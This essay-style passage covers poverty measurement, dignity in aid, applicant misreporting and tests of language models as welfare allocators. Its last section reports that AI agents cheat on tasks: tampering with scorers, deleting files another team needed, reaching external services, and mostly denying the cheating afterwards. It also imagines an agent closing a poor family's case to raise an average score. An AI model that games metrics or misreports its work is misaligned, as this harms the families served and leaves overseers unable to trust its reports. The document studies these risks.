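Researchers have asked people in poverty what being badly off means to them, and have also studied how it feels to be assessed. An agency that investigates its rejected applications can find people who qualified under its rules and got nothing, but it won't learn whether those rules capture what applicants mean by being badly off.

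### What people in poverty include

Researchers gathered the views of more than 60,000 people for the World Bank's three-book series *Voices of the poor* (2000). According to the second book, *Crying out for change* (Narayan, Chambers and colleagues, 2000), some 20,000 of them took part in open-ended discussions in 23 countries, where they could raise things that no questionnaire had listed. Participants said that "enough" for a good life was not a lot in material terms. They also wanted good relations with other people, security, and the freedom to choose and act. When they described bad lives, they talked about humiliation, shame and grief. Narayan and colleagues identified powerlessness as the common theme.

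The researchers still had to decide which of thousands of remarks belonged together. The anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford later shared that task with people in poverty. *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, De Laat and colleagues, 2019) describes their project in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country had a team of nine to fifteen people, including four to six with direct experience of poverty.

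The teams used a method called Merging of Knowledge. They set up separate groups of people in poverty, practitioners such as social workers, and academics. Of the 1,091 participants, 665 were in poverty. Each group listed characteristics of poverty and sorted them into dimensions without the other groups present, so that people in poverty didn't have to contradict their own social workers. The teams then combined the lists and discussed the result with members of every group. Finally, 32 delegates from the six countries spent a week reducing about 70 national dimensions to nine.

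| Dimension | What it covers | What the global MPI records |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | Lack of control, dependence on others | Nothing |
| Suffering in body, mind and heart | Illness, fear, shame, despair | Undernourishment and child deaths |
| Struggle and resistance | The effort and skill it takes to get by | Nothing |
| Institutional maltreatment | Institutions that ignore, humiliate or harm people | Nothing |
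| Social maltreatment | Prejudice, blame and exclusion | Nothing |
| Unrecognised contributions | Knowledge and work that others overlook | Nothing |
| Lack of decent work | No access to safe, secure, fairly paid work | Nothing |
| Insufficient and insecure income | Too little money for basic needs and social obligations | Nothing directly |
| Material and social deprivation | Lack of food, housing, schooling, health care and other necessities | The other eight indicators, from schooling to assets |

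Many official statistics cover work and income, but few cover powerlessness, stigma or mistreatment by institutions. The OECD (2019) points out that people who have lived in poverty rarely help create multidimensional measures. Alkire, who said in 2010 that she wanted to add humiliation to the MPI, was on the project's advisory panel.

Some of the nine dimensions would make poor indicators in an applicant's score. One participant in France described making new clothes out of old ones and cakes out of almost nothing. An agency that counted this resourcefulness as a strength would penalise people for coping. Institutional maltreatment depends partly on how the agency behaves. If a housing office humiliates everyone who comes in, asking applicants about it will show that the office needs to change, but not whether Rosa or the old man should get the flat.

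The list is also very general. "Material and social deprivation" covers hunger, bad schools and a lack of buses, which an agency would still have to weight. The participants weren't a random sample, so the project's findings don't show how common each experience is. The findings on old age are exploratory and come only from Tanzania, but they include loneliness and the fear of depending on others. Both would matter to the old man in the damp room, and the global MPI doesn't measure either.

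### Measuring respectful treatment

IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022) recommends that aid organisations routinely measure how respectfully they treat people. In a simple version, recipients say how far they agree with statements such as "the staff listened to me", and the agency averages their answers. But people who depend on the next payment may be reluctant to criticise, and people who are used to rudeness may rate indifferent treatment highly. A survey of recipients also misses people who stay away altogether. Practitioners in France told the ATD researchers that people no longer dared to go to the town hall because of the way staff received them. An agency could reduce some of these problems by having an outside organisation survey rejected applicants and people who never applied.

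Wein, who studies dignity in aid, cites evidence linking respectful treatment to better health, greater wellbeing and more use of services. These links could arise because well-run programmes are both more polite and more effective. Thomas and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem with an experiment. They gave 565 residents of two informal settlements in Nairobi 400 shillings, about two days' wages, and randomly varied the message that came with the money. The trial's registration (Abraham 2017, *More Than Money*) gives the wording. One message described an organisation that relieved hardship among "the poor", another described one that helped individuals pursue their own goals, and the third described one that helped people support their families and communities. Participants then chose two videos from six, of which two taught business skills and four were entertainment.

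Compared with the poverty message, the individual and community messages both raised people's confidence in their own abilities and their expectations of moving up in society. Only the community message significantly reduced the stigma they felt and led more of them to choose business videos. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group ahead of about 62% of the other, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects of the individual message.

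Crawford (2020), in *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'*, reports that words suggesting neediness had the opposite effect to empowering ones. The experiment can't show this, because everyone heard one of the three messages. The poverty message may have done harm, or the community message may have done good. Afterwards, people who had heard the poverty message answered questions about their current needs, while the others answered questions about their goals, so some of the effect may have come from the questions. That should concern any agency whose application form asks a long list of questions about needs.

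Changing the wording costs little, and it did not detectably change how much 1,400 potential donors were willing to give. Yet according to FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024), 97% of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa have mission statements that highlight what recipients lack. Agencies can also find out cheaply which wording suits a place by asking recipients. When the researchers asked recipients to predict which message would best motivate their community, the recipients ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments did.

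The form of aid affects dignity too, but the evidence is mixed. IDinsight concludes that cash is more respectful than goods. *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?* (Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki) describes the shame people feel about taking money rather than food from a charity. Who provides the aid may matter as much as its form. *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel* (Ekeland, 2021) found that in a South African township during the pandemic, food parcels from a local group exposed people to humiliation because they felt indebted to neighbours. Depending on the government did not necessarily cause the same anxiety.

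### Claiming a toilet that isn't there

A practitioner in Tanzania told the ATD researchers about a teacher who punished pupils for leaving their shirts untucked. The teacher didn't know the pupils were hiding torn shorts. Adults applying for aid may also hide their poverty, even when admitting it would bring them money.

Mexico's Oportunidades programme provided some of the best evidence. It paid families an average of about $30 a month if their children went to school and the family visited a clinic. When the programme expanded to cities, applicants went to a registration office and answered questions about their homes and belongings. Staff then visited those whose answers had qualified them. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared the answers with what staff found. The table uses figures listed by the economist Chris Blattman.

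| Item people had but denied | Share of owners who denied it | Item people lacked but claimed | Share of those without it who claimed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Tap water | 32% |
| Gas boiler | 73% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Concrete floor | 25% |

The left-hand figures probably exaggerate how many applicants hid things, because staff visited only people who had already qualified. Suppose 100 applicants own a car and half of them deny it. If 40 of the 50 who lie qualify, but only 10 of the 50 who tell the truth do, staff will visit 50 car owners, 80% of whom lied. The right-hand figures may be too low for the same reason, since staff never visited people who claimed enough goods to disqualify themselves.

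Martinelli and Parker attribute the false claims to embarrassment, which they estimate is proportional to the share of households that own the item. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the same person can hide some items she owns and claim others she lacks. Suppose that appearing to lack an item is worth $6 to an applicant in expected benefits, and that the discomfort of telling any lie is as bad for her as losing $2. The embarrassment of appearing to lack the item is as bad as losing $10 multiplied by the share of households that own it.

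She has a washing machine, which 30% of households have, but no toilet, which 90% have. Denying that she has the washing machine leaves her $1 better off (6 − 2 − 3), so she denies it. Admitting that she has no toilet leaves her $3 worse off (6 − 9), while claiming to have one leaves her only $2 worse off, for lying, so she claims it. If the expected benefit doubles to $12, she admits that she has no toilet, but a neighbour with a toilet now gains $1 by denying it (12 − 2 − 9). Martinelli and Parker likewise found that larger benefits led to more hiding and fewer false claims.

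Some applicants may have misunderstood the question, since a family that shares a toilet could reasonably say it has one. That wouldn't explain the false claims about concrete floors, or why false claims became less common as benefits grew. Studies of benefit recipients also point to embarrassment. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, 2025) linked survey answers to accurate records and found that people were less likely to conceal their benefits where more of their neighbours received them.

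Shame therefore biases a metric in the opposite direction to gaming, because it makes people look better off than they are rather than poorer. The two errors could cancel out in an average, but they affect different families. If one family gets a payment by hiding its car and another loses one by claiming to have a toilet it lacks, the programme pays the right number of families but pays the wrong one. Home visits can reveal the hidden car but not the missing toilet, because the programme never visits the second family.

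*Subsidios condicionales a los pobres* (Martinelli, 2009) explains that better statistics won't easily solve this, because the items whose absence most clearly indicates poverty are also the most embarrassing to lack. For example, four of the global MPI's ten indicators cover toilets, water, cooking fuel and floors. Household A, which is exactly at the poverty cutoff, would no longer count as poor if it claimed to have a toilet.

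An agency could visit a random sample of rejected applicants, especially those just above the cutoff, and adjust its weights for errors in both directions. It could also ask whether a family's toilet is shared or private, instead of whether the family has one. It should check how these changes affect women. At the Wilson Center event *Mexico's Oportunidades*, Martinelli and Parker reported that women were more likely than men to claim goods they lacked and less likely to hide goods they had.

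### How people judge the selection

People also have views on who or what should choose recipients. Villagers in Indonesia preferred their own meetings to a formula, while those in Niger slightly preferred a formula. Premand and Schnitzer ran the Niger experiment, randomly assigning villages in a national cash programme to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula for finding households short of food. People considered all three methods fairly legitimate, and using several committees in each village reduced the risk of manipulation in community selection.

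The difference from Indonesia may come from the procedure or the stakes. The Indonesian villagers met in public over a single small payment, while the Niger programme made regular payments and relied on committees. A preference for community selection may depend on whether people trust whoever speaks for the community. Polity's *Anti-poverty programmes can change how people see the state and each other* (2026) summarises a review that similarly concluded that design, delivery and local context determine whether transfers build trust or resentment.

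### Trading income against health and lives

Many weights in a wellbeing metric are trade-offs that recipients could judge for themselves. In 2019 IDinsight published a survey of roughly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana, carried out for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Interviewers asked people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and whether they would choose a programme that would save lives in their community or one that would give cash to many families. Respondents valued saving lives more, relative to extra income, than GiveWell had. They also valued saving young children more than saving older people.

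Asking people to choose between programmes avoids a weakness of equivalent income, because very poor people can favour a life-saving programme even if they have no money to offer for it. But a large minority chose to save lives however much cash the alternative provided, and an agency can't average such answers into an exchange rate. If six people out of ten say that one life is worth 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100 cash grants, and the other four refuse every offer, the median is 90 but there is no mean. The agency could use the median, but that would override the four who refused.

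Giving people the aid they prefer doesn't always improve the outcomes researchers measure. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes a trial in which low-income Kenyans said what amount of cash would be worth as much to them as a particular programme, such as farming advice or poultry. They were then randomly assigned to receive either the programme or its cost in cash. Those who got the option they valued more did no better on consumption, food security, psychological wellbeing or feelings of autonomy. This weakens the claim that choice makes aid more effective. A welfarist who cares about satisfying preferences could still count getting the preferred option as a benefit in itself.

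### Letting stakeholders set the weights

One answer to the charge of paternalism is to let the people affected design the metric. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part. Each participant chose between pairs of destinations that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. From these choices, a program built a model of how much weight the participant gave each factor. If someone kept accepting a longer drive to reach a poorer area, their model gave poverty more weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whether those rules or the program's model represented them better.

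For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible destinations, and the system combined the rankings by a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. With three destinations, for example, the first in each ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share.

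| Group | Ranking | Vote share, version 1 | Vote share, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pantry, school, shelter | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Recipient organisations | Pantry, shelter, school | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volunteers | Shelter, school, pantry | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Donors | Shelter, school, pantry | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In version 1, the pantry wins with 1.5 points, while the school and the shelter get 0.75 each. In version 2, the shelter wins with 1.25 points and the pantry gets 1, although nobody has changed their mind.

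When Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than staff had, without lengthening the average journey. Building the models also helped the charity notice inconsistencies in its decisions. But the families who ate the food were represented only by recipient organisations, with no vote of their own, and a pantry manager may care more about convenient delivery times than a hungry family does.

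*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes involving communities earlier, through a framework called PACT. The people affected by an AI project decide which capabilities it should expand, and researchers judge the project by whether it gives people, especially marginalised people, more real freedom. WeBuildAI produces weights only for factors already in the system, whereas a community using PACT can add others, such as safety on the way to the pantry. PACT offers guiding questions rather than a formula, so an agency could use a PACT-style discussion to choose the factors and then paired comparisons to weight them.

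Adaptive preferences are a problem for both approaches. Bondi and colleagues criticise preference-based measures for this reason, but people who choose capabilities can also undervalue the ones they have never had, and WeBuildAI would turn low expectations into weights. Discussion may help more than a private questionnaire, because hearing what others consider normal can raise people's expectations. In the ATD project, academics and practitioners could also question what people in poverty said, and be questioned in return. This brings back some outside judgement, but participants can at least argue with it.

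Participation can also reproduce inequalities within a community. Older Tanzanians told the ATD researchers that others shut them out of local decisions, and participants in Bangladesh said that nobody considered women's opinions important. Formal committees don't necessarily fix this. Kramon (2019) notes that in Kenya's main cash programmes, the local committees involved in choosing recipients include the member of parliament, which gives politicians a chance to influence who is chosen. Separate meetings for women, tenants or disabled people would help them speak, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's vote should count.

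Each ATD group met for at least half a day and usually for two days, so the groups alone took at least 550 person-days and probably closer to 2,000. That much time may be reasonable for a national index that will be used for years, but not for choosing recipients in every village. Participants can also lose income. A woman who broke stones in a Tanzanian quarry from six in the morning until four in the afternoon said that such work paid between $0.85 and $2.10 a day. Unless an agency pays for her time, two days of discussion would cost her two days' wages, and the people who help design the metric will mostly be those who can afford to lose the pay.

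## Tests of language models as allocators

A language model asked to choose between applicants has to favour one on some basis, even if nobody specifies it. A proxy means test can't run until someone has chosen what it should predict, but an official can paste two applications into a chatbot, ask which family should get the flat, and have an answer in seconds. This can make it seem unnecessary to spend time and money designing a metric with the people it affects. But an unspecified basis comes from the model's training and the wording of the question, so the agency ends up using a wellbeing metric that it didn't choose and can't inspect.

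*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt's wording can change how a model judges an allocation. The prompts told a model it was one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and what each item was worth to it. Some asked whether its share was acceptable, and others whether it would like to swap with another pirate. The researchers examined the written reasoning of three models. When the prompt described only the model's own share and asked if it was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether they had at least a quarter of the total value. When the prompt described everyone's share and offered a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless nobody had reason to envy anyone else. The same model may therefore apply a different standard when an agency asks "does this family have enough?" than when it asks "which family should come first?"

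### Ranking homeless households

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested two language models on questionnaires from 1,584 homeless households in St. Louis, which had used the VI-SPDAT to set priorities. Because the records were confidential, the researchers chose small models that could run on their own computers. They showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a longer-term placement with support, while the other got emergency shelter. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the answers into a ranking, and then repeated the whole process.

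The table gives correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Group | Llama, between its two runs | DeepSeek, between its two runs | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

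The evidence for the VI-SPDAT was weak too, so the models' low agreement with it doesn't show that they were wrong. The low agreement between runs is a more serious problem, because a household near the top of one list could be near the bottom of the next even though nothing about it had changed. The questions with the most influence also changed from run to run, and they often included ones that people had left blank. A person could therefore move up or down the list just for declining to answer a humiliating question.

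The rankings were no better at predicting whom caseworkers housed. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked a household that received intensive help above one that didn't about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Chance would be 50%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance. Caseworkers' decisions are an imperfect standard, since they also depend on which flats are free.

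The researchers could use larger models, including GPT-4, on ten published pairs of households. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about a pair again, so some of the instability in the full rankings may come from the small models. But they didn't all follow the same rule. When the only information was each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Members of the public had split similarly in an earlier experiment. An agency that changed its model supplier could switch from helping the worst off to helping those with the best prospects without anyone deciding to.

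### Contradictions within and between rankings

Some of a model's comparisons may contradict one another. Suppose it puts Rosa ahead of the old man in the damp room, the old man ahead of household D, and household D ahead of Rosa. Any ranking of the three has to overrule one of these answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such circles and calculate

*ζ* = 1 − (circles found ÷ largest possible number of circles)

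Thirty households form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. At most 1,120 of those groups can be circular. A model that produced 280 circular groups would have a *ζ* of 0.75. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce about 1,015, for a *ζ* of about 0.09.

A model can score well on *ζ* and still give a different ranking when it is run again. The researchers compared three small models on the St. Louis records and on emergency-room patients. Llama's rankings had the fewest contradictions within a run on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs but had the most contradictions within a run on three of the four.

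Poor results on the two measures need different remedies. If an agency tests a model on 30 households and finds many circles, more comparisons won't make the model's judgements more consistent. If it finds few circles but the rankings still change between runs, more comparisons should help. Passing both checks doesn't make a ranking fair, since a model that always put applicants in alphabetical order would pass both.

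This follow-up also used models with only seven or eight billion parameters, so it can't show how the far larger leading models of 2026 would rank the same households. An agency with similar confidentiality rules might also have to run a model on its own computers, though it could now choose a much stronger one.

### Dividing goods between people

Other researchers give models a division problem in which everyone's preferences are known. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the task with three goods and two people, here called Ana and Ben. The goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to Ana, and 35, 40 and 25 to Ben.

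| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 | 35 | Equality, but good 2 goes to waste |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | The most for whoever has less |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 | 40 | The largest total |

People often choose an equal division even when it is wasteful. In one problem, the perfectly equal division was the most common human answer (32.6%). GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

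Yet when the researchers offered a short menu of divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude usually did too. The models' explanations suggest that when they had to construct a division themselves, they tended to hand out goods one by one to whoever valued each highly, which rarely produces equality. They may therefore have failed partly because they didn't find the equal division, and newer models may do better. But when told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced the intended result in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse. An agency that writes its rule into a prompt should still check that the model follows it.

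Han and colleagues included a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had judged the same pirate problems. Each model matched the person it was paired with between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time, less than Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. Perfect agreement was impossible because people also disagreed with one another. But the models' disagreement with people followed a pattern, since people accepted a roughly fair share about half the time, while the models built for advanced reasoning almost never did.

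When the goods are flats, which nobody can divide exactly, a model that insisted on a division with no envy might reject a plan that all the families would have accepted. The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced pirates with refugees and treasure with disaster relief. But their problems left out need, merit and past disadvantage, so the results don't show whether a model would give priority to a disabled applicant. Like Hosseini and Khanna, the researchers supplied the value of every good as a number. Both studies therefore test which rule a model applies to a given measure of welfare, not which measure it would choose.

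### Total output against equality

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models over a long series of decisions. In each of 63 cases, a model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, among 12 recipients. Each question represented a chance to work. The recipients were themselves smaller language models of unequal ability, so giving most of the work to the strongest produced more correct answers. The score was

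score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
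| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored higher than all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour total output by default, which leads to severe inequality. Every model shared out the work less equally than random choice did. But none achieved a return above 70, while following past returns achieved 122, so the models sacrificed equality and still got much less output than they could have.

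This was partly because each recipient came with a public rating of its general ability. GPT-5 and some other highly rated models kept relying on the recipients' ratings more than on their actual performance. A model reading a welfare file might similarly give more weight to an old official score than to a recent change, such as the injury to household D's father.

Small changes to the instructions changed the results substantially. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence, its equality fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. An agency that shortened a model's answers to save money could therefore change who gets help. Threatening penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models. Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose from 0.49 to 0.72, while its return fell by about a quarter. Appeals to fairness as a value had much weaker effects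 than threats or promised rewards.

Both parts of the score measure resources: how many tasks each recipient gets, and how much output the group produces for its costs. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model considers recipients' capabilities, and its recipients have no dignity that a bad process could harm. A more relevant test would describe two applicants with the same income, one of whom can't leave home without a carer, and check whether the model accounts for the difference. It could also check whether applicants have to give the model intimate details that it doesn't need.

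### AllotNet's planted preferences

*AllotNet* uses a small statistical model, rather than a language model, to learn how people think aid should be shared. The model has 23,550 parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and its main weights are open to inspection. Its data are meant to come from an online study in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about who should get aid when the budget can't cover everyone. The study scores each option on seven ethical criteria, and the model estimates the weights that best explain participants' choices.

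A simplified case with two criteria shows the calculation. Suppose someone gives the criteria weights of 2 and 1. Family X scores 0.6 and 0.2 on them, for a total of 1.4, and family Y scores 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 1.1. The model then predicts that this person will choose X with a probability of

*e*^1.4 ÷ (*e*^1.4 + *e*^1.1) = 57%

AllotNet infers the weights from many such choices. It uses eight sets of weights and blends them according to a participant's background, because one average across many cultures might describe a rule that nobody holds. Like the food charity's participatory system, it learns from comparisons, but it also adds a small correction for patterns that weights alone can't capture.

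The true weights that real people give the criteria can't be observed, so the developer created an artificial population with known preferences. This population produced 98 million usable choices, from which the model had to recover the preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, although two were weaker than their titles suggest, according to the paper. It ranked the seven criteria in the correct order but was less accurate at sorting participants into their hidden groups, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

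Failing this test would have been a good reason to abandon the method. Passing it shows that the software can find preferences when people choose roughly as the model assumes and the data are almost unlimited. It can't show that real people weigh aid by these seven criteria, or that the criteria are the right ones. Nothing has been trained on real responses yet, and the actual study will be far smaller. The names of the criteria are secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders can't tell whether dignity is among them.

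AllotNet also includes a planner that proposes how to spend a budget. It predicts how much of a household's need each aid package would meet, then ranks the packages by need met per dollar. If $600 would reduce one family's need by 0.6 points and $200 would reduce another's by 0.3, the second family ranks higher even if the first is worse off. The planner never rejects anyone and leaves decisions to a human reviewer, but a family far down the queue still gets nothing when the money runs out.

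### Agents that cheat to raise a score

The models in these tests could only choose or advise, but an agent can also act, for example by booking interviews, updating records and closing cases. Suppose a city tells an agent to raise the average wellbeing score in its register, and three families score 2, 5 and 8. The agent could find help for the first family, or it could close that family's case, which would immediately raise the average from 5 to 6.5. Closing the case would make the score itself false, which is a different harm from the neglect that a system can cause, without manipulating its score, by ignoring whatever the score leaves out.

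Current agents differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

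| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates may not carry over to welfare cases, but an agent that cheated at even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would corrupt 400 cases out of 50,000. Cheating could also be harder to notice in a welfare office, because a false entry about a household's toilet looks like a true one until someone visits.

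Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested on hacking tasks cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that most would not admit it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one run, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems.

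A welfare agency could create the same situation by demanding a higher wellbeing score in a district that has no money left. It would be safer to keep the agent away from the records behind the score, and to judge its work by visiting a random sample of families, including those whose cases it had closed.
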